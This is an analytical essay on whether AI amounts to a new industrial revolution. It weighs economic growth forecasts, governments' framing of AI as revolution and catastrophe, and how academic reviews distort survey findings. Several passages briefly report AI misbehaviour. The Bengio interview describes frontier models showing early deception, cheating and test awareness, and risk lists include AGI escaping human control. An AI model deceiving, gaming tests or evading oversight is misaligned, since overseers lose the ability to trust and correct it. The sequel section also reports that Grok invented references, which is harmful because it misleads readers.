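The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI will take over the last tasks. Both accept weak links, which Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument and their reply on slow automation assume, and both expect the biggest gains at the end. The record since 1950 can't settle the timing, because no earlier machine could learn so many kinds of work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case,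 because it predicts earlier automation than they consider possible.

Jones also concludes that weak links, which delay the benefits of AI, may make its dangers arrive sooner. An economy has to automate nearly everything to profit from AI, but an attacker can do enormous damage by breaking a single link. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system.

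### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. They think the delay will come mainly from the people and organisations that have to adopt it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor. They reject a sudden break with the past, but they could be right even if AI is driving an industrial revolution.

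Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into products, such as a code editor. Some people adopt the products early, and everyone else adapts their habits and organisations to them much later. A new model speeds up the first stage, but the other stages proceed at their own pace.

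Safety is one reason for the slow pace. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will offend again, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals that tried a newer tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that it missed two thirds of cases. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers could improve them only as fast as they could safely test them on real roads.

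The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking anyone. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. On cars, the group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so it thinks the twenty years reflect how inefficiently AI has learned from data, which could change. It also argues that AI companies adopt their own tools at once and could use AI to improve AI long before hospitals catch up.

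Surveys of whether people use AI measure how widely it has spread, but not how much work it does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project responds that hours are a poor measure of importance because a single short session could decide a government's tariffs. That is true of some decisions, but a gain in national productivity as large as electricity's would require many hours of use.

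Later in 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such AI came into use within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The AI Futures side thought strong AGI would probably arrive within ten years.

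*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that AI could be a different kind of thing from every earlier technology, even if its effects arrive gradually. The first industrial revolution supports this, since it was slow for decades and still changed almost everything. Slow adoption is good evidence about the next ten years, but weaker evidence about how much AI will eventually change.

### From worker trials to national accounts

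The forecasts draw on studies that found large gains in workers' productivity. One followed an American firm as it gradually gave its customer service staff an AI tool that suggested replies in online chats. Their productivity rose by 14% in the first month, and the gain settled at about 25% after three months. In the other two studies, productivity rose by 40% for analysts and by 56% for programmers, who did a single narrow task. All three studies date from 2023, so the tools they tested are now several generations old.

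Even a large productivity gain from using AI has little effect on a country's productivity if people use it for little of their work. A 25% gain on 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours would raise labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, the range Narayanan and Kapoor quote for 2024. Once adjusted for labour's share of costs, as in Acemoglu's estimate, the top of that range is already most of the gain he expected over ten years, and the bottom is about a tenth of it. This calculation also assumes that people who finish early do more work.

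Investment in AI has been far easier to see than productivity gains from it. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* calculates that AI-related investment added 1.3% to American GDP, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025, before any productivity gains. GDP counts a data centre as output when a company builds it, even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. The chapter suggests that the 1.3% figure rules out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, but it doesn't rule out forecasts like Acemoglu's, which are about what businesses gain from using AI.

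Total factor productivity is a stricter test, because a new data centre adds to the country's capital as well as its output. If output grows by 3% and extra labour and capital account for 2 points of that, total factor productivity has grown by 1%. A building boom that produced little of value would eventually lower it.

Investment can still be a clue to later gains, if companies are right about what they are buying. The economist Jonathan Haskel and colleagues projected AI's long-run effect from recent spending on software, research and data. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, their central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. That would put AI in the same class as electricity and computers in the United States, but not in Europe.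 Both projections assume that AI spending will raise productivity much as earlier spending on software did.

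## How governments present AI as a revolution and as a danger

In the 2010s, governments began using the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" to justify supporting industry, and few waited for productivity figures before doing so. Warnings of catastrophe became prominent in official texts only in 2023. By 2026, one British minister was using both kinds of language within two months.

### Germany announces a revolution in advance

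Industrie 4.0 owed its success partly to economic anxiety. After the 2008 financial crisis, consultancies published a series of studies on the declining strength of the old industrial countries, and one index of manufacturing competitiveness ranked Germany only eighth. In January 2011 the World Economic Forum started three initiatives on the future of manufacturing, whose participants included people from Volkswagen, Bosch and Daimler. Industrie 4.0 was launched in Hannover three months later. According to Wahlster, the name slightly predates the Forum's initiatives, but large companies were clearly ready for a story in which factories had a future.

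In its final recommendations, published in 2013, the working group compared networked factories with mechanisation, electricity and computing. It promised that these factories would save energy and materials, lengthen older workers' careers and improve the balance between work and private life. The main danger in the German debate was losing ground to American and Chinese competitors. Research funding followed, as did a joint body, the Plattform Industrie 4.0.

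Forecasts of the economic gains were generous. One put the gain in six industries at €78 billion by 2025, then applied a 50% multiplier to cover the rest of the economy and arrived at €267.5 billion. A later comparison of such forecasts concluded that the cost of the new equipment would probably cancel out the extra growth.

*Industry 4.0 as policy-driven discourse to institutionalize innovation systems in manufacturing* (Reischauer, 2018) describes Industrie 4.0 as a way of talking that policymakers promote to get companies, universities and government to cooperate on manufacturing. It can achieve that cooperation without any revolution, so its popularity in German policy is weak evidence about what has changed in German factories.

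### South Korea, Britain, South Africa and China

South Korea's interest in AI owes a lot to a Go match in Seoul in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The government announced new money for AI within days. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in set up a Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, whose "people-centred" plan promised growth, new jobs and help with problems such as an ageing population. The plan also warned of job losses and inequality, and proposed research, training and faster networks as remedies.

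British ministers worried more that their own regulations would fall behind technology. Their white paper *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019), a statement of planned policy, described change of unprecedented speed and complexity. Scholars call it the pacing problem when technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Ministers were mostly concerned that old rules would delay good products, rather than fail to stop dangerous ones. They created a Regulatory Horizons Council to advise on which inventions needed new rules.

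In South Africa, President Cyril Ramaphosa appointed a commission on the fourth industrial revolution in 2019 and chaired it himself. Its 2020 report presented the revolution as a source of growth and jobs for a country with very high unemployment, and being left behind as the main danger. The commission recommended an AI institute, investment in skills and better data infrastructure. Its deputy chair, Tshilidzi Marwala, later argued against Moll that national plans were a sign that the revolution was real, partly citing his own work.

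Chinese leaders routinely refer to "a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation" and avoid calling it the fourth. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI calls AI the core driving force of the new industrial transformation, so China came closer than the other three governments to claiming that AI is driving the revolution. The plan promises growth and better public services, mentions risks to jobs, privacy and ethics, and aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

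In *Talking AI into Being*, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) closely read the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany as a mixture of policy and storytelling. All four strategies present AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then attach a national vision to it. A government that has declared AI unstoppable can then offer to guide the country through the change. The sample is small and the method depends on the researchers' judgement, but the pattern also fits South Korea and South Africa.

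In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (2021), Inga Ulnicane and colleagues analysed a larger sample of 49 AI policy documents from governments, international organisations and others, asking what problems the writers diagnosed and what remedies they proposed. Many writers saw the power of a few large companies as a problem and wanted a stronger role for the state and for society. Policymakers who expected AI to transform everything did not necessarily want governments to stand back. They tended to treat AI's arrival as settled while still considering how to manage it.

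### Catastrophe enters the official language

None of these plans focused on a threat to humanity as a whole. Britain's 2021 AI strategy contained a sentence about taking seriously the long-term risk of AGI that does not share human aims, but that sentence was easy to miss in a document about growth.

The Bletchley Declaration put much more emphasis on catastrophe. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on this text about frontier models. It opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and later warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

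A catastrophe usually means a very large harm from which humanity could still recover. The declaration does not mention extinction. It also does not compare AI with steam or electricity, a comparison that would have fit poorly with the signatories' main worry that no one understood well what the models could do. They promised to study the risks together and meet again, but accepted no binding limits. The signatories introduced catastrophic risk into diplomacy in a text that also covers more ordinary concerns such as bias, privacy and fairness.

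### The White House and the race

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which the White House published in January, compares AI to the industrial revolution. Its title comes from historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. The council asks whether AI could cause a second divergence, and it wants the United States to be among the countries that pull ahead. It quotes Donald Trump's promise about the AI race, that "America is going to win it".

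Governments stress economic growth as the benefit of AI. Forecasts of its effect on national output range from about 1% to more than 45%. Governments also compare countries by investment, performance and use to see who is ahead. American companies received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies, although China's public spending on AI was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to a database that covers only 10 to 20% of the total.

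The Council of Economic Advisers also reports that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. This weakens the comparison with Britain's industrial lead, which lasted for decades. An 11-month lead could still matter a great deal if AI improves fast enough, but that would need a separate argument. Usage figures are better evidence of divergence. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of generative AI use in 2024, partly because many people there lack electricity.

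The economists are less careful about Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its members have grown by an average of 2.5% a year since ChatGPT appeared, against 1.1% for the G7 group of rich democracies, and the economists find this unsurprising given the members' "forward-looking view" of technology. But Qatar signed only in January 2026, after the period the growth figures cover. Countries at different stages of development also grow at different rates for many reasons unrelated to AI.

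The economists discuss only one danger at length, job loss, and they are fairly relaxed about it. They report one study in which employment fell among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming, and others that found no such link. They appeal to Jevons' paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient engines led people to burn more coal, because new uses became worthwhile. Cheaper work could likewise create more demand for workers. Employment is now historically high among radiologists, whom some forecasters expected AI to replace. The economists accept that AI could break this pattern if it learns to work as independently as people do.

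The economists exclude AGI from their analysis because it would bring explosive growth and a very different world, yet they also note that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google are all trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Economists may reasonably restrict themselves to what they can measure, but as a result the government's case for moving faster leaves out the systems that the leading companies say they want to build. It also leaves out whether anyone could control those systems, and it does not mention human extinction.

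The resulting policies are what one would expect in a race: faster permits for data centres, tax relief for their equipment, fewer state rules and more exports of American technology. The Council of Economic Advisers calls for "constant monitoring", by which it means tracking investment, test scores and revenue. A government could follow all of these closely and learn very little about whether a project was dangerous.

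In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that talk of a race can do harm even if no race exists, because it makes rivals suspicious and makes safety work look like a delay. If a real race follows, developers have a reason to cut corners, and any winner may hold dangerous power over everyone else. Their argument is based on incentives, and they did not sample texts or measure effects. It applies fairly directly to the White House report, in which nearly every comparison ends in a ranking.

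### The factory inspectors of 1833

The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), drew a different lesson from the same period in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave at Imperial College London on 12 October. He began with children in the mills. Parliament had passed laws to protect them, but the state could not enforce those laws until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that new laws achieve little without institutions that have the expertise to act on them. He presented the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than a hundred technical experts, as one such institution.

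The benefits in the speech are modest and concrete, such as new medicines and more time for care workers to spend with people. The dangers include lost jobs and fake intimate images of women and girls. Narayan also said, almost in passing, that "we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence", a far bigger claim than anything in the White House report.

The American economists asked which countries the industrial revolution made rich, while Narayan asked who suffered for it. Both are fair questions about the 19th century. The same comparison can support deregulation in one country and inspectors in another, which suggests that it does little to determine policy. Governments seem to choose the part of the history that supports what they already want to do.

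### Burnham's tipping point

Prime Minister Andy Burnham issued his warning of 30 November 2026 while giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament. He was answering a question from one of them, Liam Byrne, about AI systems that improve faster than anyone can make them safe. The transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows Burnham reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute had just sent him.

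According to the letter, companies already use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development. The institute believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though it remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

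Burnham read the institute's doubts aloud, but his office left them out of the statement it released, and within an afternoon an uncertain expert judgement had become a firmer political one. The Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching" a dangerous tipping point, its term for the point at which AI can improve itself without human direction. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he told the committee "we're at the tipping point". By his office's own description, the second version goes too far, because the institute did not know whether AI could build better AI without people.

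He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that an attack that appeared to involve AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. These attacks are a good reason to improve defences, but they are much weaker evidence that humans are losing control of AI, since the people misusing it are still directing it.

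Burnham, who did not want to sound like a prophet of doom, spoke of health research and productivity, and told Byrne and the other members that the aim was the greatest benefit for humankind. He proposed four principles (human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI for good) as the basis for a "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027. At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI. The government also planned a law requiring essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

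Trump had taken almost the opposite position in September. He dismissed warnings of a threat to humanity as a hoax, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026), and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The budget of the American counterpart to the AI Security Institute is consistent with this position. ABC News puts it at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. The contrast had softened a little by the end of November. After talks between Trump and China's president, Burnham referred to "guardrails" as Trump's own phrase.

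### A minister worries about extinction

Two days after Burnham's evidence, a British minister, Narayan, went further. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, reported that Narayan had suggested he was worried AI could lead to the end of humanity. According to 蕃新聞's *英國人工智慧部長憂AI致人類滅絕 建議民眾開兩個帳戶防駭* (2026), a Taiwanese report on his radio interviews, he was "very worried" and suggested that people consider opening a second bank account, as he has done, in case hackers use AI to break into financial systems.

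The advice makes sense for a frozen bank account but does nothing about extinction. "Very worried" is also hard to interpret, because a sensible person could be very worried about a 1% chance of extinction or a 50% one. The remark adds no new evidence about the risk, though it shows that a minister now thinks it acceptable to say such a thing on the radio.

Narayan's tone changed quickly. At the end of September, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported his appeal for stronger defences after others had warned of extinction. A few days later, in PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026), he complained of too much "doomerism" and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism". The two views are compatible, and the institute's letter came between the two statements. *UK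 wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers in October as still struggling to agree on which risks their rules should address.

### Does the language mislead people?

Critics suspect that talk of revolution makes AI seem inevitable, so that people stop asking whether they want it. They also suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as unfair decisions about housing or welfare.

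There is decent evidence that official texts present AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach found this in all four of the strategies they studied, and Narayan told his audience in October, "I won't promise that we can stop change." Studies of documents cannot show whether readers come to believe it. To test that, researchers could give some people a text that calls AI an industrial revolution and others the same text without the phrase, then ask both groups how much difference laws could make. The phrase can also be used to argue against inevitability, as Narayan did when he used the factory inspectorate to argue that governments have choices.

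In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern overall.

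That is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction leaves less for other problems. It is less useful for judging governments, because reading a few headlines takes a minute, while a cabinet has to divide staff, money and time in Parliament among problems for years. A minister could remain just as worried about discrimination as before and still never act on it.

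The evidence on that point from Britain in late 2026 is mixed. Burnham warned about loss of control but also promised action on cyberattacks, which were already happening, and the Prime Minister's Office pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But Parliament's human rights committee had asked in September for protection against discriminatory AI, and the government missed its mid-November deadline to reply. Talk of extinction may have contributed to the delay. However, the White House economists never mention extinction, and they do not discuss discrimination in housing or welfare either, so governments can evidently neglect such harms without that distraction.

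## What academic reviews say, and the evidence behind it

Official texts rarely show where their claims about AI come from, but academic reviews should, since their purpose is to gather other researchers' findings. Velarde's review combines the claims about a new industrial revolution, existential risk and global monitoring. It is only eight pages long and has 47 references, so those claims are fairly easy to trace to their sources.

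### What Velarde's review contains

Most of the review surveys AI research up to 2019, and the parts on benefits, risks and strategies are short. Velarde reports that experts think AI could bring the world closer to ending war and poverty. Her two sources, neither of them research on war or poverty, are a DeepMind blog post about a version of AlphaGo and a web page by the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on dangerous technologies.

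The risks she lists include biased algorithms, job losses, accidents and autonomous weapons. More than 4,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter against an arms race in such weapons. She counts six international organisations and almost 30 countries that had adopted AI policies since 2015. She lists the policies' topics, such as ethics, safety and competitiveness, but doesn't ask whether any of them worked.

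The phrase "existential risk" appears only in the abstract. In the body, Velarde writes a few sentences about superintelligent machines that could repeatedly improve themselves and might threaten life, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She adds that conscious machines might have goals that conflict with humanity's survival. She doesn't estimate the probability of extinction or explain how the AI of 2019 could lead to it.

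Velarde takes from Schwab the idea that the revolution's speed is unprecedented, and she remarks that innovation seems to outpace policymaking, but she connects neither point to extinction. The abstract mentions speed and existential risk within three sentences, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily assume that the review links them. The abstract also suggests that cooperation may achieve the common good, which Velarde calls "plausible but remote" in the conclusion.

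### Four outlooks

Velarde sorts opinions about AI's future into four camps, which she took from Makridakis's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2017):

- Optimists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect robots to do the work while people connect their brains to the cloud and spend their time as they like.
- Pessimists, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, expect people to hand over one decision after another until machines are effectively in charge.
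- Pragmatists, such as OpenAI's Sam Altman, think that regulation and tools that extend human abilities can keep AI under control.
- Doubters, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, think that machines will never match human intelligence.

These camps can overlap because they answer different questions. Doubters disagree with everyone else about whether such AI is possible, optimists and pessimists disagree about whether it would be good, and pragmatists have a view about what to do. Someone who wants regulation because they expect disaster without it is both a pessimist and a pragmatist. The pessimists' fears also vary greatly in severity. Some fear extinction, while others fear a future in which machines make all the important decisions, which Makridakis comments "may not be a bad world".

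Neither author counted how many people belong to each camp. Makridakis says the vast majority of views about AI's future are negative, but he gives no figures to support this. He also reports a poll at a conference on AGI in which 51 of 60 participants expected it to be good for humanity, though people who attend such a conference are hardly typical.

### Makridakis's table of inventions

Velarde cites Makridakis as predicting that the AI revolution will be in full force within twenty years and will probably affect society more than the industrial and digital revolutions combined. Makridakis says almost exactly that in his conclusion. Elsewhere in the paper, he presents the scale of the change as his opinion.

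He lists inventions in three columns, one for each revolution, with their later widespread uses underneath. The digital column, for example, runs from the ENIAC computer of 1946 to the smartphones of 2015. The AI column starts with a neural network that read handwritten digits in 1990 and reaches AlphaGo in 2016. By analogy, he expects self-driving cars and computer translation to be in widespread use in the 2020s, and machines to reach human intelligence in the 2030s.

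The table doesn't measure how much any invention changed the economy, and its AI milestones include Furby, a talking toy. The analogy can suggest that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, but it can't show that the effects will be larger. Makridakis argues separately for larger effects, on the grounds that AI could take over practically all mental tasks, while computers took over only standardised ones. That is a sensible reason to expect a large effect, but it leaves open how soon AI will manage the remaining tasks, which economists such as Jones dispute.

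He also argues that inventions now reach widespread use faster. By his count, more than 200 years passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Henry Ford's affordable car, 20 between ENIAC and a mass-produced IBM computer, and 10 between the first mobile phone and its commercial launch. But the first gap separates two different inventions, while the other two separate early and later versions of the same one.

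Makridakis reviews his own 1995 forecast of what computers would do by 2015. He got the general direction right, including online shopping, banking, video calls and medical advice. He admits that he missed how important the internet, smartphones, search engines and social networks would become, and these were the main causes of the change.

He grades some predictions generously. For example, he counts as correct the prediction that by 2015 there would be "little need for people to do repetitive manual or mental tasks", but later in the paper he cites a McKinsey estimate that machines could take over 78% of predictable physical work, which means people were still doing it.

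Makridakis concludes that forecasters tend to underestimate technology. Forecasts about AI have often overestimated it, and he understates by how much. In 1958 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This happened in 1997, 29 years late, but Makridakis gives the delay as 21 years. A 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years was 32 years overdue when his paper came out, and he calls the miss "about a decade".

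### What the expert survey found

Velarde writes that some experts consider AGI "could occur by 2075". Her source is Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

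The typical respondent therefore thought such a machine was as likely as not by 2040 and very likely by 2075. Velarde's sentence isn't false, but she picked the most distant date and left out the probability. This makes AGI look 35 years further away than it did to respondents, so careless reviews can play down AI as well as exaggerate it.

The correct figures also need care, because Müller and Bostrom left the 28 respondents who ticked "never" for the 90% date out of the averages. Counting them would probably have pushed the median past 2075. People from two conferences on AGI supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and they expected AGI sooner than the other groups did. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and their median date for the 50% chance was 2050. Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied,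 but only three answered, too few to show whether the majority who stayed silent thought differently. Müller and Bostrom wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts and did not offer the dates as well-founded predictions.

Such opinions can also change a lot in a few years. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when researchers from another survey answered again in 2019, their combined date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. All these answers predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

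Velarde used the survey only for the date, but it also contained better support for her abstract than anything she cited in the abstract or the body. Müller and Bostrom asked what the long-run effect on humanity would be if such machines existed. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance of a good or extremely good outcome and an 18% chance of an extremely bad one, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. The average chance of an extremely bad outcome was 24% among the AGI conference participants and 8% among the most-cited researchers.

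### A sequel written with a chatbot

Makridakis returned to the subject in *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (Makridakis and Michailidis, 2025), which he wrote with a colleague, Maria Michailidis, using the chatbot Grok 3. He now splits AI into a narrow revolution and a general one, which makes AGI the fourth revolution on his list. They gave Grok a title, an outline and his earlier papers, then checked its 2,000-word draft and expanded it to almost 7,000 words in about a month.

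They acknowledge that the main drawback was that Grok often made up convincing references. They spent a lot of time correcting these, but some errors remain. They cite an article about Finland's basic income experiment for the claim that humanoid robots could cut production costs by up to 20%. They credit four different forecasts about world GDP, including one that AGI could double it by 2050, to a single 2016 McKinsey article about which kinds of work machines could take over. They also give the share of employees working from home in 2015 as 37%, although the 2017 paper they copied the figure from gives 23%.

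Makridakis and Michailidis describe four futures and assign a combined probability of 70% to "Utopian Synergy" and "Regulated Progress", 20% to "AGI Dominance" and 10% to "Developmental Stagnation". They give reasons, such as safety research and the European Union's AI Act for the good outcomes and competition for the bad one. But they describe no survey, model or calculation that turns these reasons into numbers, and the same reasons would fit 50%, 40% and 10% just as well.

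The 20% refers to a scenario that includes superintelligence beyond human control, but also mass unemployment. Its detailed example is a medical system that makes 10,000 wrong diagnoses a year in the United States, which would be terrible but which humanity would recover from. Quoting the 20% as a risk of extinction would therefore be a mistake.

### Reviews that explain their methods

A systematic review uses search rules that other researchers can repeat. For one such review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) searched three databases in August 2020 for journal articles on the subject. They found 136 records, removed duplicates and articles that didn't meet their criteria, and added five from reference lists, ending with 16 articles.

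Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions, five used some form of modelling, two assessed existing laws or standards, and one was a survey. Only three described what the AGI would actually do. McLean and colleagues considered this a serious weakness, because it is hard to assess a system's risks without knowing its tasks and goals. This is the most useful finding of their review, and a less systematic method would probably have missed it. Velarde does not show how much research her statements about superintelligence are based on.

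McLean and colleagues also limited their search by excluding books, preprints and conference papers, although they acknowledge that computer scientists publish much of their new work at conferences. They assumed that someone will build AGI and left out commentaries on the different viewpoints, so people who doubt that it will be built hardly feature. They recorded each article's method but did not list a quality score in the data they collected. A risk could therefore make their list through either a philosophical argument or a mathematical model, without any indication of which was stronger.

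The list has six categories: AGI that escapes control, AGI with unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor machine ethics, inadequate management and existential risk. These overlap, since escaping control is one way an existential catastrophe could happen. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) later presented the list as one of its risk frameworks, which is reasonable as long as readers treat the categories as concerns and not as findings about what AGI would do.

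The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies more on its contributors than on search rules. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series. For this edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned about losing control of AI, and Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect its effects to be smaller or slower. An outsider could repeat McLean's selection of evidence but not this report's, though they can see who made it and that the contributors hold different views.

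In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch, the report's chair said that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until the past year, when frontier models began to show early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's ability to recognise, for example, that it is in a test). These observations show that models can behave in worrying ways, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The report leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, because the evidence doesn't settle it. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so readers can accept its evidence without accepting a set of policies.

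Governments will soon have another international review to compare with Bengio's. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites both.

### How a claim hardens

Velarde wrote a narrative review, in which the author chooses the sources and connects them in prose. Such a review can show that an idea exists, who holds it and how it relates to other ideas. It is a poor guide to how common a view is or how likely an event is, because readers can't see what the author left out. Velarde reports one survey on AI timelines, whereas Makridakis reported three, including one from 2016 in which a quarter of the 80 respondents said that superintelligence would never arrive.

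Claims can also change as one author cites another. Müller and Bostrom's survey has appeared in several forms:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Machines that can do most jobs: 50% chance by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Makridakis | The same dates, from "hundreds of AI experts" at conferences |
| Velarde | AGI "could occur by 2075" |
| McLean and colleagues | An intelligence explosion between 2040 and 2070 |
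| Makridakis and Michailidis | AGI: 50% chance by 2040, 90% by 2075 |

An intelligence explosion is accelerating progress caused by AI improving AI. Müller and Bostrom's survey didn't ask when one would happen, and McLean and colleagues also cite an older survey. Only 170 people replied to Müller and Bostrom, though Makridakis refers to "hundreds of AI experts", and two of the four groups surveyed were a Greek professional association and a list of highly cited authors. The blog Wait But Why had earlier described the survey in nearly the same words as Makridakis, who may have relied on a second-hand account.

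Simple copying errors matter too. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the most-cited researchers' date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence as 2040 instead of 2050. It also gives one group's response rate as 43% instead of 49%, apparently because 43 people in that group replied.

Other claims become accepted because nobody checks them. Agbaji, Lund and Mannuru (2023), in *Perceptions of the Fourth Industrial Revolution and AI's Impact on Society*, say that Schwab coined the term "fourth industrial revolution", but the term is decades older. The mistake has little effect on their study, for which they interviewed 15 people. Three of them couldn't say what the term meant.

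The claim about global monitoring changed the most. It began with Daniel Faggella, who wrote for the technology news site TechCrunch in 2016 that thinking about AI's risks is hard, engineering safeguards is harder, and working together globally to implement and monitor initiatives is hardest. Makridakis quoted this at the end of his paper, with no evidence for the ranking. In his abstract, he named a different "greatest challenge", which was to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding unemployment and inequality. Velarde then credited the ranking to Makridakis, without mentioning Faggella, and repeated it in her abstract as one of the review's main conclusions.

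Its meaning also shifted. Faggella seems to have meant initiatives to make AI safe. Velarde writes about "collaborative projects" in a passage on using AI for the United Nations' development goals. People who quote her abstract may think it refers to monitoring dangerous AI projects, which is a different task because partners in a development project usually want others to see their results, while a company or government secretly building a dangerous system does not.

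## What "speed" means and how it is measured

Schwab's first reason for declaring a separate revolution was velocity, but the word covers at least four speeds: how fast AI's abilities improve, computing capacity grows, people and firms adopt AI, and institutions respond. Fast change in one is weak evidence of fast change in the others. A company can fill a data centre with new chips in a year when its customers barely change how they work. Schwab's comparison of the spindle with the internet measured only adoption, so it couldn't support a claim about all four.

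### Exponential growth can be slow

Steady growth of any percentage is exponential, including the roughly 2% a year by which American output per person has grown for 150 years. Schwab also contrasted a linear past with an exponential present, which does not fit this record.

| | Growing 2% a year | Doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 2% | About 152% |
| Time to double | 35 years | 9 months |
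| Value after ten years, starting from 100 | 122 | About 1 million |

Even Britain's very slow growth in the 1780s and 1790s was exponential, so exponential growth alone doesn't distinguish a fourth industrial revolution from the first. The growth rate might, if someone measures the same thing in both periods.

Exponential growth also doesn't have to last. The number of people using a new product often multiplies at first and then levels off once nearly everyone who wants it has it. The resulting S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential one early on.

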